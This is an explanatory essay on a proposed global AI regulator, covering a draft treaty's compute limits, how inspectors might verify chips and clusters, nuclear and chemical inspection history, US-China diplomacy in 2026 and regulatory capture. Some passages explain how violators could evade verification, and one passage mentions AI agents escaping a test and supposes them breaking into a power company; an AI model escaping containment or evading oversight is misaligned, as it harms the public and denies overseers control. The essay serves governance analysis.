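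If the warehouse contains a secret cluster, the council can require more monitoring, make Japan give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may hack the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews it afterwards. Japan couldn't escape by leaving the treaty, because a country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, and members may still attack it later if it resumes the work.

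The deadlines look too slow for the most obvious form of cheating. The company's 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, before Japan had to acknowledge a question, so only monitors already inside the building could stop the run in time. This is less alarming because the limit is deliberately far below the level at which Scher and colleagues expect danger. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips almost four months, which leaves plenty of time for questions and an inspection, but 100,000 chips could finish it in about 12 days.

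### What inspectors could see

Chips are probably the easiest thing to monitor because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors used in them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for the specialized memory these chips need. Belfield notes that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Items on the international control list for nuclear trade have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. But China is building its own supply chain, and inspectors would need access to that too.

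Monitoring only new chips would miss those people already own. New chips may soon outnumber old ones, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. To find them, governments could study sales records from the past few years, interview technicians who build data centres, and require owners to register their chips. Even a secret state project probably bought its chips from a company that kept records.

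Larger data centres are easier to detect. One with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its buildings and electricity demand, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Their treaty nevertheless requires governments to find every cluster of more than 16 chips.

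After inspectors find the chips, they still have to work out what the chips are doing. The treaty allows running a finished model, called inference, but bans large-scale training. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could let a company keep its chips and replace the cables with slow ones. They could also measure power use, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that measuring a whole data centre's power use won't work if the building also houses other power-hungry computing. It recommends that AI data centres do nothing else, and that governments keep them away from military bases, where an inspector might learn secrets unrelated to AI.

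Devices built into the chips might eventually let inspectors monitor them remotely. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that devices that could withstand government tampering would take two to five years to develop, and a year later they knew of no significant progress. Until such devices exist, inspectors would have to be on site, or the chips would have to be switched off.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, so that a cheat who evades one might be caught by another. Its methods include satellite images, cameras, information from companies that supply data centres, and checks on a building's design for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from the IAEA. If six independent methods each had only a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. But real methods aren't independent.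 A government that puts its chips in a bunker on an army base may hide them from satellites, inspectors and informants all at once.

### Small clusters, better algorithms and stolen models

A violator could split a large training run across many small sites. A hundred groups of 16 chips would cost about $50 million and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked together perfectly. Slow connections between the sites would make the run take longer, but researchers are trying to solve that problem. Scher and colleagues would ban both this kind of training and the research to improve it. Cameras and satellites are of little use for finding chips in a hundred ordinary offices, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work.

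Better algorithms are a more serious problem for any threshold based on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would be as capable as one trained with about 8×10²⁵ FLOP today. To keep the same control over capabilities, the monitoring limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

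Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design almost all current language models use, saved about two years' worth of compute by itself. The head of the technical body could tighten the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need the council's approval. But this could happen only if someone had told the body about the discovery.

This is why the treaty forbids or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. It's much harder to see how anyone would detect a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and hope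 that most researchers will obey the law and that some coworkers will report those who don't.

Limits on training also don't prevent the theft of models that have already been trained. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, gets the result of a huge training run without doing any training. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a capable government. Companies may have improved their security since then, but a treaty that allows existing models to keep running leaves their weights available to steal.

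The treaty also depends on existing models being unable to do much AI research themselves. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this was still roughly true, and that monitoring the use of finished models would be much harder than monitoring training. Their judgement of what models can do already looks dated after the AI company staff's letter of July 2026. In the version published that month under the same title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still say the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective.

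### What nuclear and chemical inspectors found

Most of these plans borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison say that AI is useful across the whole economy while a bomb has one purpose, that private companies develop AI, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts that these differences are large but doesn't think they make the comparison useless. The works also use the comparison to describe rivalry between states more precisely, to learn from policies that failed, and to show that governments once took very ambitious ideas seriously.

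One such idea was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to give an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. In works that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, finds that Soviet spies got past even the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The spying matters for MAGIC because the safety of a single secret laboratory would depend on preventing its discoveries from leaking.

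The comparison with the IAEA is most useful for judging how well inspection works. The agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It is good at noticing when material goes missing from sites it knows about, but its record with secret programmes is more mixed.

**Iraq.** In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported no diversion. Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at a complex the inspectors were visiting, in buildings they had no right to inspect. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they uncovered and dismantled the programme. When inspectors returned in 2002, they found no sign that Iraq had revived it. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search teams later reached the same conclusion.

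In 1992 IAEA inspectors analysed samples from North Korea's nuclear complex and found that the country had produced plutonium more often than it claimed. American satellite images also pointed to hidden waste sites, which the IAEA asked to inspect in 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, but expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty the following year and tested a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions failed to stop North Korea.

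In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA hadn't known about. Syria cleared away the ruins and let inspectors visit once, in 2008. The inspectors still found uranium particles, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very probably been a nuclear reactor. Syria refused further visits to the site for years, and the Security Council took no action.

**Iran.** An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments exposed another, at Fordow, in 2009. A 2015 deal gave inspectors unusually close access, and they repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits and removed monitoring equipment. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, and at the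 end of that year inspectors still couldn't account for its highly enriched uranium.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar record. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that a member has declared. In 2017 they confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, but a few months later someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with Novichok, a nerve agent that Russia had developed and never declared. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

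Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the chemical weapons treaty, which makes them much harder for an accused government to block. But no member of that treaty requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. Governments may have worried about revealing their sources, prompting a request against themselves, or finding nothing. A formal power to inspect can therefore do very little if no government is willing to use it first.

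Nuclear inspectors did well only where governments gave them access. In Syria and Iran, outsiders found the most important secret sites before the inspectors did. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on foreign intelligence in the same way, as Scher and colleagues expect. In North Korea and Syria, the inspectors eventually found good evidence of a violation, but nobody used it to restore compliance.

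AI would be easier to monitor than nuclear weapons in one respect, because fewer factories make the essential equipment, but harder in others. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect from a demolished building years later, but a training run leaves nothing comparable once someone has wiped the disks and moved the chips. Inspectors would also have less time, since a large cluster could complete a forbidden training run in days, whereas the IAEA aims to discover within about a month if enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb has gone missing. A regime that keeps the number of nuclear powers down to nine has arguably done well, but an AI regime that missed one project would have failed if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone.

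### More access means more to capture

Almost every gap in verification has a remedy that gives the inspecting body more power. The table shows some of these powers and how someone who captured the body might abuse them.

| Task | Power the body needs | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Check a country's rules | Access to its laws and regulators | Refusing certificates to rivals |
| Catch forbidden training at a known site | Inspectors on site, with access to code and data | Copying designs, delaying competitors |
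| Find hidden clusters | Searches at short notice, intelligence from members | Spying on unrelated military work |
| Prevent forbidden research | Interviews, records of where scientists work, auditors inside companies | Intimidating researchers and critics |
| Stop a country that openly defies the rules | Remote control of chips, permission to use force | Shutting down a country's AI, excusing an attack |

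Inspections have been used for spying before. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, as American newspapers revealed in 1999. Scher and colleagues' treaty requires inspectors to protect secrets and forbids them to remove data from a training facility. But it also requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China. A Japanese or Indian company would therefore have to trust both governments as well as the inspectors.

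Governments could make monitoring less intrusive, but it would then detect fewer violations. The treaty allows for less physical access and more automated checks at sites that matter to national security, because armies and spy agencies won't welcome foreign inspectors. A government would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project at those sites.

Some of the stronger measures would be hard to reverse. Scher and colleagues mention one that they leave out of their draft, in which American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's data centres that can permanently shut down the chips. The aim is to stop a country from leaving the treaty and racing ahead. Another option is to put a lock in every new chip, so that the chip works only while several governments keep renewing its licence. Either would make cheating much less attractive, but would also let whoever controlled the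 switches or licences cut off the AI that a country's hospitals, banks and army had come to rely on.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian purposes. They reply that the present course is worse, since a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This comparison assumes those people could control it. Scher and colleagues argue for the treaty mainly because they think those people probably couldn't, so by their own account the present course is more likely to lead to extinction than to a worse tyranny.

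MAGIC would be the most valuable of the four to capture. Whoever controlled it would run the only legal project to build superintelligence and could shut down everyone else's. A captured certification body could do real economic damage by refusing certificates, but it would have no model of its own and could not shut down anyone else's. It would also be unlikely to find a secret military project, which its rules wouldn't cover anyway.

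## Would the leading states accept such a body?

The leading states would probably not accept a global regulator at the moment, and one would achieve little without the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. As of late November 2026, the American government rejects global governance of AI outright. The Chinese government says it is open to oversight through the UN, but has made no public offer to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Both have agreed to weaker arrangements, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology.

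### What rivals refused in 1946 and accepted in 1957

In early 1946 a committee advised the American government that inspectors alone could never stop countries from secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons. It proposed an international authority that would itself control every dangerous step, from uranium mining to enrichment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN that June, added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the authority was working.

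The Soviet government instead wanted countries to ban nuclear weapons first, destroy them within three months, and then negotiate about controls. It also refused to give up its veto. Each government was asking the other to take the bigger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb project and admit inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no good way to check what the Soviet Union was building. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was useless without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

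President Eisenhower proposed something much weaker in 1953, and it became the IAEA in 1957. The agency helped countries use nuclear technology for power and medicine. It could inspect only the materials and equipment it had supplied or that governments had placed under its supervision, and it had no authority over either superpower's weapons. Both superpowers joined. They gave up almost nothing and gained a way to sell reactors abroad with some assurance that the buyers wouldn't make bombs. The agency's powers grew after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which required inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but not in the five that had them.

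This history is only partly encouraging for an "IAEA for AI", because it shows that rivals may accept an inspectorate that mainly restricts other countries. To stop a race between the United States and China, a regulator would have to restrict both of them, and the IAEA never restricted the American and Soviet arsenals. Those limits came from treaties between the two governments, starting in 1972, and each side at first checked the other mostly with its own satellites.

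### The United States

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, stated the American position in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that AI governance "must be local" because different peoples have different needs, and that international bodies use risk as an excuse for bureaucracy and centralisation. He said this approach makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control", and that policies focused on speculative risks entrench incumbent companies.

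The official American objection includes a fear of both kinds of capture. It would be more persuasive if Kratsios had aimed it only at powerful bodies, but he also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no authority over anyone, maintains "a general atmosphere of fear".

The United States also has commercial reasons to object, since a global regulator could delay the AI products that its government is trying to sell. Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them abroad, and he announced several programmes to help poorer countries buy American AI. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on chip and mineral supply. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, told the summit that governments should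 not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The American government can already restrict other countries' AI without accepting any restrictions itself. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued new rules on 16 November limiting remote access to certain advanced chips, and that the Chinese government opposed them. A treaty would interest the American government only if it provided something that export controls can't, such as limits on what China does with chips it already owns or makes for itself.

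At home, too, the administration prefers voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and Tanner and colleagues note that it disclaims mandatory licensing. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable and doesn't bind any foreign developer. Outside auditors could still be useful later, since an international inspectorate would need people who know how to examine these companies.

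In September Kratsios told the UN Security Council that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and criticised warnings that AI could "kill us all". He also asked the world to call AI "superintelligence", so American documents now use the word for systems much less capable than those it usually describes.

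However, the administration doesn't reject all international cooperation on AI. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios gave his New Delhi speech shortly before the summit was expected to issue a joint statement. According to Brookings, the United States then endorsed that statement, the Delhi Declaration, along with China, the EU and every other G7 country. The administration seems willing to talk and sign declarations as long as nobody else gains authority over American companies. Washington might therefore accept Altman's proposed US-led forum, though mostly because the forum would bind it so little.

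### China

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai a year later. Tanner and colleagues report that it will tentatively be based in Shanghai, and that Chinese officials present it as a platform for deepening cooperation on innovation. As described so far, it would not license developers or inspect data centres.

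The Chinese-led organisation resembles the early IAEA, which attracted members by offering them technology. Poorer countries might get access to Chinese models and computing, and China would get customers and influence. The organisation could conceivably acquire inspectors later, as the IAEA did. But the IAEA's inspections became more ambitious because both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from building bombs, and the United States is unlikely to help strengthen an organisation led by China.

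At the UN, China sounds much more open to regulation than the United States. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That framework would suit Beijing for reasons unrelated to safety, because China has a veto in the Security Council and a slower race would probably hold back the leading country most.

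The Chinese government risks little by supporting oversight as long as the Americans are certain to refuse it. Beijing has not yet had to choose between an agreement and keeping foreign inspectors out of its military laboratories. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected a proposal for a strong international regulator of atomic energy from the United States, which was then ahead in the technology. The roles now look reversed, but China might well reject a specific plan for the same reasons the Soviet Union did.

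China's answer would probably depend on what the regulator limited. If an agreement froze each country's computing power at its present share, the United States would keep about five times as much as China. Chinese commentators already object to a similar imbalance in nuclear weapons. After Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on nuclear risks in November, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) argued that three-way negotiations would be unfair and unrealistic because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'.

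A limit on the size of each training run, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would treat the United States and China more equally because both would face the same ceiling. The United States would have to leave more of its advantage unused, which should make the limit easier for China to accept and harder for the United States. A workable agreement might need to combine the two approaches, for example by letting the United States keep more chips for running finished models while holding both countries to the same training limit.

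### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the September summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for discussing serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

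Even a vaguely defined channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a disaster. Suppose American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company. The American government could quickly tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack and share what it knew about stopping the agents. This would reduce the risk of war but not the risk of an escape. A government could also decide not to call because it was embarrassed by the accident or wanted to hide the project behind it.

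On 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent added that the two governments expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He warned in the same speech against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better tests might convince sceptical officials in both countries that a danger was real. But learning how a rival tests its models doesn't give a government access to the results or the models, so neither could use the exchange to find out whether the other was training something it had promised not to.

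The leaders also discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff (2026) reported that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". According to the Chinese account in the same report, which is more general, Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent's version goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which concerned decisions to use nuclear weapons.

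*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is still involved in the decision, and each army could decide for itself which actions count as major. Foreign observers would also struggle to tell whether a person or a program had chosen a target. Even if both armies kept the promise, it would only partly reduce extinction risk, because companies could still train a system that nobody can control.

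At a press conference the next day, Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". This was a change of tone from September, when he had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (quoted in Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also said that only older chips should go to China and that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted by Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, and the chip restrictions fit that interpretation.

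Neither government has announced a limit on training or a right to inspect the other's data centres, and there is no penalty for breaking any of these promises. Such promises would change very little in a prisoner's dilemma, and even a trust dilemma requires some verification, which doesn't exist yet.

### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership, but most of its work on AI is research and discussion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in its first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Their choice may help governments trust the panel, but it also leaves the panel far from being a regulator.

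The panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought together all 193 member states in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the meeting. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with developing and using AI, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments apparently worry more about missing out on AI than about the risk of it killing people. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to meet after that.

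The Security Council could be much more powerful, because it can impose legal duties on every UN member. It did this in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get, which would bring AI within the Council's remit.

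The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. The American and Chinese representatives then took opposite positions, with Kratsios, for the United States, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

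If the United States and China agreed, and no other permanent member used its veto, the Council could create binding rules for every country quite quickly. This might be the easiest way to extend a deal between the two countries to others that later become able to build dangerous systems. It can't replace that deal, since either country could veto the resolution. Resolution 1540 passed partly because it restricted terrorists and placed few new burdens on the permanent members' own arsenals.

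On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on "a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", as dpa-AFX reported. He wants countries to develop it within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His call leaves the framework's form open, so it could be anything from a voluntary checklist to the beginnings of a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to continue the discussions. He also said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies. If he's right, his framework's success depends mainly on two governments that could block or ignore it.

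### The middle powers

Other countries have been trying to agree on rules without waiting for the two leaders. France organised the most detailed attempt, the Paris Call of 9 November. Its text, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to a common framework for testing the most capable models and to publishing non-sensitive results. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to have a way of shutting their models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents.

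The Dutch government listed nine states as signatories of the Paris Call (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies, perhaps because some names were added later. Two weeks later, President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States didn't sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc.

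CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the Call as too weak. It sets no shared limit on risk, so a company can promise to be able to shut down its model without any agreement on when it must do so. Signatories promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but that promise means little in a country with no such standards. On institutions, they promise only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

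Macron argued in his message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets, which would give those principles force. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, similarly wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. If Japan, Britain, Canada and the EU all did this, an American company would lose a great deal by refusing. But each government would have to pass its own laws, and like the EU AI Act, these would be weak on models that a company never sells.

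The signatories' one other source of leverage is the Dutch government's control over ASML's exports of chip-making machines. Restricting those exports could slow the growth of computing power almost everywhere. The Paris Call does not require the Dutch government to do this. The Netherlands also joined Pax Silica in June and would probably hesitate to use ASML against the wishes of the United States.

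| Arrangement | American and Chinese participation | Binding rules | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | American government and companies | None | Outside auditors |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments | None | None announced |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | None announced | None announced |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Both governments in the Dialogue | None | None |
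| Paris Call | Some American companies | None | Independent testing, at the developers' discretion |
| Bridgetown framework | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The Paris Call comes closest to describing what a regulator would do, but it does not include the United States or China, the two governments that matter most. Those two governments are the ones needed to stop the race, but their bilateral dialogue has covered almost nothing of what a regulator would do.

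### The December G20 and after

The next chance for progress is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The American hosts have narrowed its agenda to deregulation, energy and technology, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026), so the summit itself seems very unlikely to produce a plan for a global regulator. Trump and Xi are expected to meet there for the fourth time this year, and they could make their guardrails more specific. Agreeing on a list of incidents that each side must report would be a modest improvement. Exchanging figures on the chips in each country's largest data centres would be a bigger one, because inspectors would later need figures to check.

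Trump went from dismissing guardrails to promising them in about two months, during which technical failures in the United States led him to replace his cyber director. A worse incident might shift his position further, or change Xi's. The American and Soviet governments agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but they took almost another decade to agree on the first limits on their nuclear missiles.

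## How could AI companies capture the regulator?

Economists have warned for more than fifty years that companies often want regulation, because a regulator can keep their competitors out. Kratsios used this argument in New Delhi when he said that policies focused on speculative risks entrench incumbent companies. AI companies could also capture a regulator in the opposite way, by keeping its rules too weak to restrain anyone.

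### What industries want from regulators

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hinder substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. Stigler thought that industries usually prefer restrictions to money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. American quotas on imported oil, for example, cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his figures, refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive if they had not had to share it with every new refinery.

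Stigler's best evidence concerned control over who could enter a market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry up to 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. A global regulator that licensed large training runs would have the same kind of power over new AI companies.

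Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate it with him. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, with the line about industries acquiring regulation as the main example. The economist Sam Peltzman prefers a milder version of the theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he thinks even rules with real health or safety benefits can reduce competition, because large companies can afford the paperwork more easily. His examples are the testing of new drugs and the American banking rules of 2010, which led many small banks to close. If Peltzman is right, an AI regulator could favour the largest developers even if none of them had captured it.

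Small companies sometimes benefit from politics, however. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. Small AI developers might win exemptions from a global regulator, which would help competition and possibly harm safety.

### Three firms against 300 million people

Suppose a rule gives three firms a total of $10 billion and costs 300 million people $40 each. The public loses $12 billion, so the country is $2 billion worse off, but each firm gains about $3.3 billion. If $100 million of lobbying raised the chance of getting the rule by five percentage points, that would be worth about $167 million to a single firm. A citizen who spent an afternoon studying the rule and writing to a politician could save at most $40, and the letter would almost certainly change nothing.

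The public could afford to fight back, since a $30 million campaign would cost each person 10 cents. But people who didn't contribute would benefit just as much as those who did, so most would leave it to somebody else. Mancur Olson explained this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a small group, by contrast, each member gets a large share of whatever the group wins, and the others notice if someone isn't paying. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will usually beat unorganised consumers.

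A global regulator would probably make the imbalance worse. The same $12 billion divided among 8 billion people comes to $1.50 each, and those people have no shared parliament where they could object.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that schools, lawyers, media companies, and the healthcare and financial industries could also try to influence a central AI regulator, because AI threatens their business. For example, doctors might ask it to forbid chatbots from giving medical advice. These groups would have much less reason to lobby a body that dealt only with extinction risk, which is an argument for giving a global regulator a narrow job.

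### How to prove capture

Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) distinguishes a narrow meaning of the term, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them, from a broad one, in which special interests influence any kind of government intervention. The broad meaning suits AI better for now, because companies can influence a treaty long before it creates an agency.

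A company liking a regulator's decision doesn't prove capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, Carpenter argues that anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest required, show that the industry deliberately tried to move policy away from it, and show that policy moved as a result.

Suppose a global regulator exempts models that developers use only internally. OpenAI might welcome the exemption, but governments might have insisted on it to keep inspectors away from military work. Better evidence of capture would be an early draft without the exemption, a company's request for it, and officials who changed their minds without learning anything new about the risk.

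Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the industry makes regulation worse but the public is still better off than with none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without any. Someone who accepts capture to avoid extinction is presumably hoping for the weak kind.

### What experts have seen in AI policy

*AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (Metcalf, 2025) gives three reasons why AI is prone to regulatory capture, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026). The technology changes quickly, the companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These probably reinforce one another. Rapid change forces a regulator to keep revising its rules, and each time it needs advice from the companies, which have the money to provide a lot of it.

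Dickinson treats capture as a reason to avoid special laws for AI and rely on general ones, such as those on fraud and injury, which courts can adapt case by case. This approach is reasonable for harms such as defamation by a chatbot, but poor for extinction, because no one would survive to bring a case.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful evidence on how companies influence AI policy. It draws on 17 anonymous interviews, held in January and February 2024, with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The interviewers asked what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted, then showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

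The table gives the most-cited channels in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, with an invented example of each at a global regulator.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example at a global regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies persuade it to study misuse by customers and ignore what they do internally |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet the delegates who are drafting the rules |
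| Academic capture | 10 | Its scientific advisers depend on companies for grants or computing power |
| Information management | 9 | A company reports the tests its model passed and leaves out the others |
| Status | 7 | Delegates defer to a famous chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for articles and events that make the rules look unnecessary |

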